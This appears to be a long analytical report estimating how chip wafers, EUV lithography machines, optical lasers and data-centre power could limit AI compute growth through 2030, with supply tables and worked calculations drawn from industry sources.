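SemiAnalysis estimates that phone chips account for about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. At the time, phone companies had placed orders that assumed slight growth in sales, but expensive memory was pushing up phone prices, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would instead fall by 10 percent or more. A 10 percent cut in phone wafers would free about 44,000.

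They calculate that a quarter of the phone wafers, about 109,000, would be enough for 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, or only 6.4 per wafer. The die size and yields given earlier imply 15 to 25 per wafer, or 1.6 to 2.7 million GPUs.

SemiAnalysis is most likely counting all the N3 chips that a working GPU needs. Patel says a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. A gigawatt powers 290,000 to 400,000 GPUs, or 5 to 7 per wafer, which is close to the figure in the article. The GPU dies alone should need only 12,000 to 27,000 of those wafers. CPUs and networking chips would have to use the rest, which seems like a lot, so SemiAnalysis may also be assuming low yields. The estimate of 0.7 million is reasonable for complete systems but too low as a count of GPU dies.

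A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers, so a 10 percent cut in phone wafers would free enough for 0.8 gigawatts, and a 25 percent cut enough for 2 gigawatts. Phone makers might give up wafers because memory is expensive, so the wafers may become available just when there is too little HBM to use them.

The reserve also shrinks quickly as AI's share of N3 grows:

| Year | AI's share of N3 output | Extra N3 wafers for AI if other customers give up a quarter of theirs | If they give up all of them |
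|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 17% | 67% |
| 2027 | 86% | 4% | 16% |

AI companies can't count on getting all the wafers that other customers give up. Patel says TSMC prefers to supply server CPUs before accelerators, because it considers CPU demand steadier. Some of those CPUs work alongside accelerators, but others run ordinary cloud services.

### New fabs and converted tools

In October, TSMC confirmed that it would spend $60 to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, up from the $52 to $56 billion it had planned in January. It expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, but it hasn't given a figure for 2027. Analysts' forecasts average about $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion.

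Most of the 2026 budget will produce wafers in later years. 张 gives these dates for new N3 fabs:

| Fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new N3 fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional N3 fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Even the first of these may not reach full output until 2028 or 2029. The Arizona date is slightly earlier than TSMC's previous plan.

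TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to N3, which is faster than building a fab, but some of those tools may have been making AI chips already. Chiam and colleagues expected NVIDIA to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, and Blackwell still needs the 5-nanometre lines. Conversion will help more once Blackwell production winds down.

TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, but from a fairly small base. N2 brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33 percent for N3. In March, Patel said N2 was suitable only for phone chips so far, although AMD had already chosen it for the compute dies of its MI400 accelerator. At first, N2 will probably help AI mainly by freeing N3 capacity as phone chips move to N2. SemiAnalysis's figure of 86 percent already includes some of this shift. Later accelerators will need N2 capacity too.

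### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung and Intel are TSMC's main competitors at this level, but neither can easily take over an order for Rubin dies. Engineers design a chip for one company's manufacturing process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the layout, testing new samples and raising the yield again. A customer that began this work in late 2026 would probably not get large volumes before 2028.

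Samsung has won orders for two of Tesla's AI chips, AI5 and AI6, but Tesla is also developing versions for TSMC to make. Samsung can take some AI work, but its 4-nanometre lines will probably stay full through 2027.

Intel's most advanced process in production is 18A. Intel uses it for its Panther Lake laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel's previous laptop chips, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake, used TSMC's N3, so every laptop chip Intel makes on 18A instead can free N3 capacity. Patel says Apple has also talked to other manufacturers because TSMC is squeezing Apple's supply. Over the next two years, Intel and Samsung may help AI companies more by taking phone and PC chip orders from TSMC than by making accelerators. But by 2027, TSMC will have few N3 wafers left to free this way.

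Asked about these competitors in July, TSMC said that they had money and government support but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust would decide the outcome, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). TSMC has an obvious interest in saying so, but almost all the main accelerators still use TSMC, which partly supports its claim. However, a long enough shortage gives customers a reason to pay for a second design.

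Another possible source of leading-edge wafers is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Wei said on an October call that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity there, and that TSMC would have to operate any such fab. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain saw the call as a display of TSMC's bargaining power. The talks could give Terafab the experience it lacks, but Wei announced no agreement, capacity or opening date. If construction started in 2027, the usual timetable would put first output in 2029 or 2030 and full output a year or two after that. Terafab would also need EUV machines, which TSMC and all its competitors buy from the same company.

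### How EUV machines could limit AI compute

Patel argues that the supply of ASML's EUV machines will be the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. Building new fabs, memory plants and packaging lines can ease the shortages in those areas, but every advanced fab needs EUV machines.

Patel counts 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre class and 170,000 DRAM wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin systems. In each lithography pass, a machine exposes the whole wafer to one pattern. Each N3 wafer goes through about 70 passes, of which about 20 use EUV.

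N3 passes per gigawatt = 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes. Each needs far fewer, around five on average, but there are three times as many of them.

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

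He rounds this to three and a half, which means three and a half machines can print the chips for one gigawatt in a year.

The rest of the argument concerns the number of machines. Patel puts the installed base at 250 to 300 and assumes that ASML delivers 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That makes roughly 700 machines at the end of the decade:

ceiling = 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new AI chips per year

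This is a high ceiling. Patel estimates that US data centres will add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 gigawatts that year, which would take about a quarter of the machines. But Patel argues that Anthropic, Google and Musk's companies want similar or larger amounts, and that phones, PCs and ordinary servers need the machines too.

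### Machines that AI shares with other chips

The 200-gigawatt figure holds only if every EUV machine in the world is used for AI. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts added in 2026 would take 70 machines, or about a quarter of the installed base. If AI's share of machine time rose to half by 2030, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts.

EUV capacity is still a soft constraint, because AI companies can easily afford to outbid other users for it. Patel puts the price of three and a half EUV machines at about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI compute costs around $50 billion. But leading-edge wafers were also a soft constraint in 2025, and by SemiAnalysis's figures most of the N3 reserve will be gone by 2027.

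Memory makers also need EUV machines, and Patel's calculation already includes those used to make memory for AI. If a 5-nanometre wafer needs about 15 passes, processors and networking chips account for roughly 1.2 million of the 2 million passes per gigawatt, and DRAM for 0.8 million. On that assumption, a gigawatt requires 2.1 machines in logic fabs and 1.4 in DRAM fabs.

The split between logic and DRAM fabs matters because a machine in a DRAM fab can't print processors, and chipmakers can't easily move it. ASML takes each machine apart for delivery, and reassembling and testing it takes many months. If 525 of the 700 machines were in logic fabs and 175 in DRAM fabs, the logic machines could support 250 gigawatts but the DRAM machines only 125. Memory would then be the limit, even if memory makers used EUV only for AI.

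Memory makers currently use only about a quarter of their DRAM wafers for HBM, but they are buying machines quickly. ASML expected its sales of lithography systems to grow by more than 75 percent for memory and more than 25 percent for advanced logic in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The blog post *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) reports that memory accounted for 51 percent of ASML's shipments in the first quarter.

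Patel's 170,000 DRAM wafers may not include the ordinary DRAM that each Vera CPU uses. The HBM alone would need about that many, since one wafer supplies roughly two Rubin GPUs. At 768 gigabytes per CPU, half of what NVIDIA first planned, the CPU memory would add 50,000 to 70,000 wafers per gigawatt and raise the requirement from three and a half machines to about four.

### How many machines ASML can build

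ASML has raised its production plans since Patel's interview. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. Patel had expected ASML to take until 2030 to reach slightly more than 100.

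The table compares his assumptions with two extensions of ASML's plan. The totals include the 250 to 300 machines already installed.

| | Patel, March 2026 | ASML's plan, no growth after 2028 | ASML's plan, then 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines built in 2026 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2028 | – | 110 | 110 |
| 2029 | – | 110 | 143 |
| 2030 | About 100 | 110 | 186 |
| Total at the end of 2030 | About 700 | 730–780 | 840–890 |
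| Ceiling at 3.5 machines per gigawatt | 200 GW | 209–223 GW | 240–254 GW |

Even the fastest expansion raises the ceiling by only about a quarter, because many of the machines that will be working in 2030 already exist. All three totals slightly overstate chip output during 2030, since machines that arrive late in the year will print few chips that year.

ASML is speeding up production mostly by finishing each machine sooner. It is cutting the time a machine spends in its cleanrooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same cleanrooms can then produce 38 to 47 percent more machines. That is enough for the increase planned for 2027, but the 2027 and 2028 increases together come to 69 percent, so ASML will need further time savings for 2028. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML does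 not expect to need new cleanroom space.

Suppliers may be harder to speed up. Each machine contains about 18 special mirrors, made mainly by the German company Zeiss, where Patel estimates that fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML's summer announcement suggests he was too pessimistic about how soon these suppliers could expand, but it doesn't show that they could double their output again.

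### More wafers per machine and more compute per wafer

Patel's ceiling is too low because he deliberately ignored improvements in the machines. He notes in the interview that ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. A brighter source exposes a wafer faster, but doubling its power wouldn't double the machine's output, because moving and aligning the wafer also take time. A 30 percent increase in the average machine's output would raise the ceiling from 200 to 260 gigawatts.

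Chipmakers can get some of this improvement on machines they already own. ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed equipment in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). That total includes other kinds of lithography machines.

ASML also sells a newer type of EUV machine, High-NA, which prints finer detail. Intel already uses it for some layers of Panther Lake. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that these machines were available for work 84 percent of the time in July, and that ASML hoped to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030, so they will probably add little to AI chip output before then.

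The number of passes per wafer can change too. TSMC's second version of N3 used far fewer EUV layers than the first, which made it cheaper. But newer nodes may need more passes, which would cancel some of the gain from faster machines.

Changing Patel's assumptions gives these ceilings for 2030:

| Assumption | New AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 200 GW |
| Four machines per gigawatt | 175 GW |
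| ASML builds 110 machines a year from 2028 | About 215 GW |
| Each machine exposes 30% more wafers | 260 GW |
| AI gets half of all machine time | 100 GW |
| All four changes together | About 120 GW |

The last figure is six times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects in the United States in 2026. Starting from 20, yearly additions would have to grow 57 percent a year to reach it by 2030. TSMC has forecast similar growth in its AI accelerator revenue until 2029. The required growth would be lower if the starting figure included data centres outside the United States. EUV could plausibly become the limit around 2030, but whether it does depends more on AI's share of machine time than on the number of machines ASML builds.

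AI companies could also keep increasing the computing work they do for several years after EUV limits how many gigawatts they can add each year, because GPUs keep getting faster. Patel says that NVIDIA triples or quadruples the performance of its GPUs every two years, and that Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation at generating text with certain large models, even though both use the same class of node. Part of that gain comes from putting two dies in each GPU, which uses more wafer area, but much of the rest comes from better design and faster links between chips.

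Chipmakers could also go back to older nodes, since they can produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using older lithography machines and more steps. Patel's interviewer pointed out that NVIDIA's B100 does only about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the 7-nanometre A100. Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because a model has to be split across more of the slower chips, which means sending more data over slow links. But his comparison of Hopper and Blackwell shows that designers can gain a lot without a new node, and he accepts that some of those gains would carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Such chips would use more electricity for the same work, so they would be most useful if power were plentiful.

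### A shortage of machines before 2030

The supply of EUV machines could limit new fabs well before AI reaches any of these ceilings. In October, ASML said its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of customer demand, and that it was looking for ways to expand by more than 30 percent in 2028. Nordqvist reports that some customers have already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030.

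Customers may be inflating their forecasts, but ASML had nearly sold out its 2027 production by July, and TSMC's finance chief said in October that equipment supply was tight.

In 2026, TSMC lacked cleanroom space for more machines, so buying them would have done little to raise N3 output. By 2028, TSMC should have up to four new N3 fabs in production, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will also be filling new memory plants. If ASML can't supply enough EUV machines for all of them, cleanrooms will be partly empty, and the supply of those machines will determine how quickly processor and memory output can grow.

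## Switches, optical links and lasers

Accelerators installed in racks still need switches, cables and optical modules to work together. Industry reports often call these links a bottleneck, which can mean either of two problems. Slow links leave running accelerators idle part of the time while they wait for each other's data. A shortage of networking parts keeps accelerators from going into service at all. Only the shortage can make interconnect the binding constraint on the number of working accelerators, although operators can partly trade one problem for the other.

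### What slow links cost

Suppose each step of a training run takes 80 milliseconds of calculation, followed by 20 milliseconds of waiting for data from other accelerators:

share of time spent working = 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators then does as much work as 8,000 that never wait. If the links were half as fast, the wait would double to 40 milliseconds, and the cluster would do the work of about 6,700. Real training software avoids some of this waiting by calculating and sending data at the same time.

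If the operator can buy only 77 percent of the networking parts it wants, it could connect 7,700 accelerators at full speed and leave 2,300 idle. The cluster would then do the work of 6,160. Or it could connect all 10,000 and give each one 77 percent of the planned bandwidth. The wait would rise to 26 milliseconds, and the cluster would do the work of about 7,550. With all 10,000 connected, the 23 percent shortage of parts reduces the cluster's work by only 6 percent. The reduction would be 13 percent if the accelerators had already been spending half their time waiting.

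### Switch chips

A switch chip takes in data on one port and sends it out on another. NVIDIA and Broadcom are the main suppliers for AI clusters.

Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth to other racks, according to Chiam and colleagues. Large clusters connect their GPUs through layers of switches. A two-layer network that lets every GPU use its full bandwidth needs 4.8 terabits per second of switch capacity per GPU, made up of 1.6 into the first layer, 1.6 out of it and 1.6 in the second layer. The largest version of NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Photonics switch has 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, as 许 reports in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻*, so the network needs about one of these switches for every 85 GPUs.

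Two layers of such switches can connect about 65,000 GPUs, which would draw roughly 160 megawatts. A bigger cluster needs a third layer, unless the operator splits the ports into slower ones. The table shows how the design changes the number of parts. It assumes one optical module at each end of a link and eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second in each module. The two laser columns are alternatives.

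| Network | GPUs per switch | 1.6-terabit modules per GPU | Lasers per GPU, one per lane | Lasers per GPU, one per four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, copper from GPU to first switch | 85 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Two layers, all optical | 85 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Three layers, all optical | 51 | 6 | 48 | 12 |

The newest switch chips, including Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, use N3 wafers, so TSMC's new N3 fabs will also add capacity for switches. Suppliers publish little about lead times. Arista builds switches around chips it buys. Its revenue grew by about 38 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and it raised its growth forecast for the year to 40 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*. Such growth would be difficult in a severe switch-chip shortage, though Arista might have grown faster with more chips.

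Switch chips are unlikely to hold back accelerators for long. NVIDIA buys N3 wafers for both, and it has little reason to make GPUs that its customers can't connect. If it runs short of switches, it can shift some wafers from GPUs to switches.

### Optical modules

Optical modules convert electrical signals to light and back. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink had the highest sales of data-centre modules in 2025, followed by Coherent of the United States, according to Vallo's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*.

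TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) forecast that shipments of optical modules running at 800 gigabits per second or more would rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. If HBM demand in 2026 corresponds to about 15 million accelerators, that is roughly four modules per accelerator. However, most of these modules run at 800 gigabits per second, and an all-optical Rubin network needs four modules per accelerator running at 1.6 terabits per second.

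Vallo expects shipments of about 150 million modules in 2026 and 2027. If that is the total for both years, subtracting TrendForce's figure of 63 million for 2026 leaves 87 million for 2027, an increase of 38 percent. Module shipments would then grow about as fast as the number of accelerators if that number rose 40 percent.

Module makers can add assembly lines in months, but they depend on other companies for the parts inside. Most modules contain a digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that cleans up the signal. Marvell and Broadcom are major suppliers, and the newest DSPs also need N3 wafers. Over short distances, buyers can choose linear pluggable optics, which still need lasers but omit the DSP and rely on the switch chip to clean up the signal. Omitting the DSP also cuts a module's power use by half or more, according to IEEE ComSoc.

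### Indium phosphide lasers

Silicon can guide light and switch it on and off, but it produces light very poorly. Nearly all fast optical links therefore use lasers made from indium phosphide, a more expensive material that manufacturers process on much smaller wafers.

Makers of optical modules use two main types of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) includes a modulator that writes data onto the light, and each lane in a module needs its own EML. A continuous-wave (CW) laser supplies only steady light, and a separate silicon chip writes the data. One CW laser can feed several lanes, so a module needs fewer lasers.

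Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric make about 72 percent of EMLs, according to TrendForce figures that I-Connect007 published. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric have the most CW capacity. TrendForce expects suppliers to double their combined capacity in 2026, to about 50.7 million lasers a month.

If capacity rose steadily over the year from half that level, factories could make only about 456 million lasers in 2026, fewer than the 504 million needed for 63 million modules with eight lasers each. CW lasers reduce the number needed, but some lasers fail their tests. Vallo argues that the main shortage is of lasers reliable enough for large cloud companies, and that the supply of raw indium phosphide wafers is a smaller problem.

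The market research firm LightCounting estimated in both April and August 2026 that demand for fast optical parts was about 30 percent above supply, so supply covered about 77 percent of demand. In 2025, LightCounting expected the laser shortage to limit growth until the end of 2026, according to Lightwave's *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030*. In April 2026, it still expected the shortage to end by the end of that year. This now looks too optimistic, since in late November *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained.

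Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in mid-2026 that the company was shipping over 30 percent less than customers wanted, and that the indium phosphide shortage would become worse than the memory shortage. By October, Lumentum had sold out until early 2029, according to 张 in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年*. It was about 70 percent short of near-term demand for some products and expected to be 30 percent short on others until 2028.

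Hurlston has an interest in saying this, because investors value Lumentum partly on how long they expect the shortage to last. Lumentum may also be a poor guide to the whole industry. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reports that Lumentum and Coherent together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity. TrendForce's figures make that doubtful, at least by number of lasers, because Coherent is not among the top three companies (Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric), which together account for only 55 percent.

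Some of the reported demand may be double ordering. IEEE ComSoc reports that cloud companies that used to buy from two or three optical suppliers now buy from five to seven. A nervous buyer could place the same order with several of them.

### How fast laser makers can expand

Coherent doubled its indium phosphide capacity in a year and expects to more than double it again by the end of 2027, according to *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* (Ehsan, 2026). Much of the gain comes from moving from 3-inch wafers to 6-inch ones, which have four times the area and, Coherent says, already have higher yields. 许 sees this as the main reason the laser shortage could end sooner than the memory shortage, since memory makers have to build new fabs.

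Hurlston is less optimistic, saying that companies like his need three to five years to add new capacity. Yet Lumentum increased capacity twelvefold in two years at its main Japanese plant. His estimate probably applies to new sites, while existing plants can grow much faster until they run out of space. Equipment also limits expansion. IEEE ComSoc reports that the machines that grow the laser's crystal layers are on back order.

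Buyers are helping pay for the expansion. NVIDIA invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in March 2026, and Hurlston says large cloud companies are willing to fund new capacity. Coherent has also signed a contract worth about $20 billion over five years with an unnamed AI company, but revenue from it won't start growing until early 2028.

### Why the shortage hasn't capped chip output

A laser shortage affects operators when they install accelerators, but it doesn't stop TSMC or the memory makers from producing them. The best-known idle racks, at Amazon and Microsoft, lacked power.

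LightCounting thought sales of Ethernet modules could have doubled in 2025 if laser makers had had more capacity. According to 许, they grew 82 percent, so the shortage kept sales about 9 percent below their potential. If operators shared out the missing bandwidth as in the earlier example, a gap of that size would have reduced their clusters' work by roughly 2 percent.

NVIDIA had reserved so much EML capacity by late 2025 that lead times stretched beyond 2027, and TrendForce found that other buyers were looking for second suppliers and different designs. Many turned to silicon photonics, which uses CW lasers. This eased the EML shortage but contributed to a shortage of CW lasers.

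Copper can replace optics over a few metres. NVIDIA already uses it for NVLink inside the rack, and using it between the GPUs and the first switches as well would halve the number of optical modules in a two-layer network. Operators can also install fewer links between the upper layers of switches and accept some congestion.

AI companies can usually afford the optical modules they need. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) implies spending of about $1,700 on modules for each of 15 million accelerators. A B200 rented at October's price earns that much in 12 days. But AI companies can't get many more lasers by outbidding other buyers, because they already buy most of them. Hurlston says telecom customers order lasers by the hundred, while NVIDIA and the cloud companies order them by the hundred million. Lasers are therefore a hard constraint,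 though operators can stretch the supply they have.

### Larger linked systems

NVIDIA would need optics for much of NVLink's traffic to extend it beyond a single rack. NVLink gives each Rubin GPU 3.6 terabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 0.4 for the network between racks. In an all-optical two-layer network, each GPU needs two optical links of 0.4 terabytes per second, or 0.8 in total. Adding one optical NVLink connection would raise the total to 4.4 terabytes per second, 5.5 times as much.

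Co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts beside the switch chip, could offset most of this. NVIDIA says its co-packaged switches use a quarter as many lasers per port. If that held for every link, the number of lasers per GPU would rise by only about 38 percent. But the claim covers only switches, and the lasers they use are more powerful and harder to make.

According to 鲍 in *Lumentum电话会*, Lumentum expects demand for these lasers to rise sharply in the second half of 2027, with large-scale use in 2028. Vallo doesn't expect co-packaged optics to noticeably reduce sales of ordinary modules for three years, so at first the new lasers will mostly add to demand.

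The next table estimates how much the number of lasers per accelerator could change by 2028 before demand exceeds supply. It starts from LightCounting's 30 percent gap in 2026.

| Laser supply in 2028 compared with 2026 | Accelerator numbers grow 40% a year | Accelerator numbers grow 55% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | −22% | −36% |
| 3 times | +18% | −4% |
| 4 times | +57% | +28% |

Tripling laser supply in two years seems achievable, given Coherent's plans and the industry's doubling in 2026. If the number of accelerators grew 40 percent a year and co-packaged optics saved as many lasers as NVIDIA says, the tripled supply would let about two-fifths of accelerators use optical NVLink, but not all of them. With the same growth but without those savings, moving even a quarter of accelerators to optical NVLink would raise the average number of lasers per accelerator by about 113 percent,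 and even a fourfold increase in supply would fall short. Faster lasers would help, because one that carries 400 gigabits per second replaces two that carry 200. Lumentum demonstrated a 400-gigabit EML in 2026.

### When interconnect could bind before 2030

Interconnect would become the binding constraint only if memory, wafers, packaging and power could all support more accelerators than operators could usefully connect. In the training example, laser supply would have to fall to about a third of what operators wanted before slower links reduced their computing work by 30 percent. The shortage in 2026 was much smaller.

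A severe shortage would most likely come in 2028 or 2029. By then, NVIDIA and others may be moving the fastest links from copper to optics, and memory makers will have opened many of their new fabs. Interconnect could become the binding constraint if co-packaged optics took longer than expected to reduce the need for lasers, or if laser makers struggled with yields on larger wafers. This would be more likely if AI companies came to depend on models that run across many racks at NVLink speed, because slower links would then hurt performance more. Semiconductor Engineering's *All AI Data Center Interconnects Will Be Optical Within 5 Years* predicts a complete move away from copper, which would remove one of the main substitutes for optical links.

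A disruption to raw material supplies could bring the date forward. About 70 percent of the world's indium comes from China, according to IDTechEx research cited in PIC Magazine's *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics*. Producers recover it as a by-product of zinc production, so they can't easily increase output when laser makers need more.

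## Power, construction and finance

Even an accelerator with all its memory, packaging and network links cannot be used until an operator installs it in a building with enough power. Morgan Stanley's analysts think the industry is running out of such buildings. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) quotes them as writing that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". If they are right, extra memory or wafers would mostly end up in warehouses. Similar warnings in 2024 were premature for the industry as a whole, and the figures behind the new warnings often measure something narrower than the headlines suggest.

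### What the shortfall estimates measure

In August 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that US data centres would need about 68 gigawatts of power between 2026 and 2028. The Motley Fool (2026) reports that projects under construction account for 15 gigawatts of this, and available or contracted grid capacity for another 15. That leaves 38 gigawatts, or 56 percent of the total, covered by neither.

This is the power that developers still had to find in August 2026, not a forecast of the shortfall in 2028. A data centre typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Many sites due in 2028 therefore did not need to be under construction yet.

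The 38-gigawatt shortfall also doesn't count ways to get power without waiting in the grid queue. *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the ones Morgan Stanley prefers: gas turbines, fuel cells, sites beside nuclear plants and converted Bitcoin mines. By October, the bank put the shortfall through 2028 at about a third of the power needed for the chips it expected companies to sell. If that estimate counts these workarounds and starts from the same 68 gigawatts, they supply about 15 gigawatts and leave a gap of about 23.

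In late 2025, Morgan Stanley projected a power shortfall of 44 gigawatts before workarounds and about 13 after, according to *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power for data centers through 2028*. It therefore expected workarounds to supply about 31 gigawatts, twice as much as its newer figures imply.

In May, Goldman Sachs forecast that about 60 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for the next year would open on time, and about 50 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. The historical rate for the coming year is 72 percent. A site that opens six months late counts as a miss in this forecast. Some of the other misses were never serious plans, because developers often apply in several regions and build only on the best site. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the forecast when it warns that only half of planned capacity might be built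 at all.

Even after this discount, Goldman expected US capacity to grow by 13.6 gigawatts in 2026 and 36.3 in 2027, up from 8.5 in 2025. In November it raised the 2026 figure to 18 gigawatts, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026). Its forecast rose by about a third in six months, despite frequent reports of delays.

Currence, an energy data firm, tracks 777 announced data centres of more than 50 megawatts each. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* that about 16 gigawatts of this capacity was due to open in 2026 and only 5 gigawatts was under construction, a gap of 11 gigawatts. But Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had already reported in February, citing Sightline Climate, that 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. The July figures therefore probably describe the start of the year.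 In October, Bryant cited Currence for the claim that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had yet to break ground.

Currence expects 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts to be late, so 8 to 11 gigawatts should arrive on time. It saw only 5 gigawatts under construction, so it evidently thinks that its count misses some sites or that some developers build very fast.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, go further and say satellite images show the two largest cloud companies alone building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for sites the largest cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5 percent for leased sites. That stability doesn't prove the forecast is right, but Goldman's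 upward revision supports it.

The disagreement is larger for 2028. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports that Goldman thinks another 52 gigawatts could open that year. Added to Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2027, that makes 106 gigawatts in three years, far more than the 68 Morgan Stanley says are needed. But developers have not started about half of the capacity planned for 2028, and without it the total is 80 gigawatts. At the 70 percent average utilisation that Goldman assumes, 80 gigawatts of capacity would draw 56. The reduced total would therefore be an 18 percent surplus if Morgan Stanley's 68 gigawatts refers to capacity, or an 18 percent shortage if it refers to average use.

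### Where the time goes

The lead times below come from Lichtenberg, Knuhtsen and colleagues, Goldman Sachs and Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data centre | Five to seven years in some regions, seven to ten in several cities |
| Grid connection and construction for a new power plant | About five years (median) |
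| Gas turbines | Several years |
| Transformers and switchgear | More than a year for most critical equipment, three to five years for one transformer part |
| New factories for electrical equipment | Two to three years |
| Construction of the data centre | 18 to 24 months after permits |

Developers can do many of these steps at once, so the slowest step matters more than the total time. If the grid connection takes six years, getting a transformer sooner doesn't help. If the developer generates power on site instead, turbines or permits may become the slowest step.

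Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the whole high-voltage installation has to wait for a particular bushing, an insulated fitting in large transformers, for which suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years. Several major manufacturers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Buyers pay deposits to hold their places, which favours the richest. Some also quietly buy from Chinese manufacturers.

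Labour is scarce too. Goldman estimates that the United States will need 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, according to *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck*, and Bryant reports that top electricians earn $750,000. Developers can reduce on-site work by ordering prefabricated sections from factories.

North American data-centre construction slowed in late 2025 even though demand seems to have remained strong. Capacity under construction fell by nearly 6 percent in the second half of the year, while vacancy reached a record low of 1.4 percent, according to CBRE research cited in Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026). In Northern Virginia, construction fell 29 percent, which Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* attributes mainly to a lack of grid capacity and land.

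### Permits and local opposition

In May, Goldman named supply chains and labour as the most common causes of delay. But in October it linked local opposition to 76 of the 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed since January. Both findings can be true if shortages delay many projects slightly while opposition stops fewer projects for longer.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats who favour limits on data centres won in several places, including Texas and Georgia, which both have many data centres. Goldman thinks a policy change after the elections could slow growth in power demand, 凤凰网 reports.

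The effect of such limits on total capacity depends on where they apply. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted at least 12 states that by April had bills to pause construction, but argued that local bans had mostly passed in places with no data centres. Maine nearly adopted a statewide ban, which its governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Companies that meet resistance also often withdraw and build somewhere friendlier.

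Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants to stop issuing new data-centre permits until the state passes laws to protect residents, 凤凰网 reports. Texas and Virginia together account for 36 percent of the capacity that Goldman expects in 2028, or 19 gigawatts. If Texas has half of that and developers there have yet to start half of their projects, a long pause in permits could delay around 5 gigawatts.

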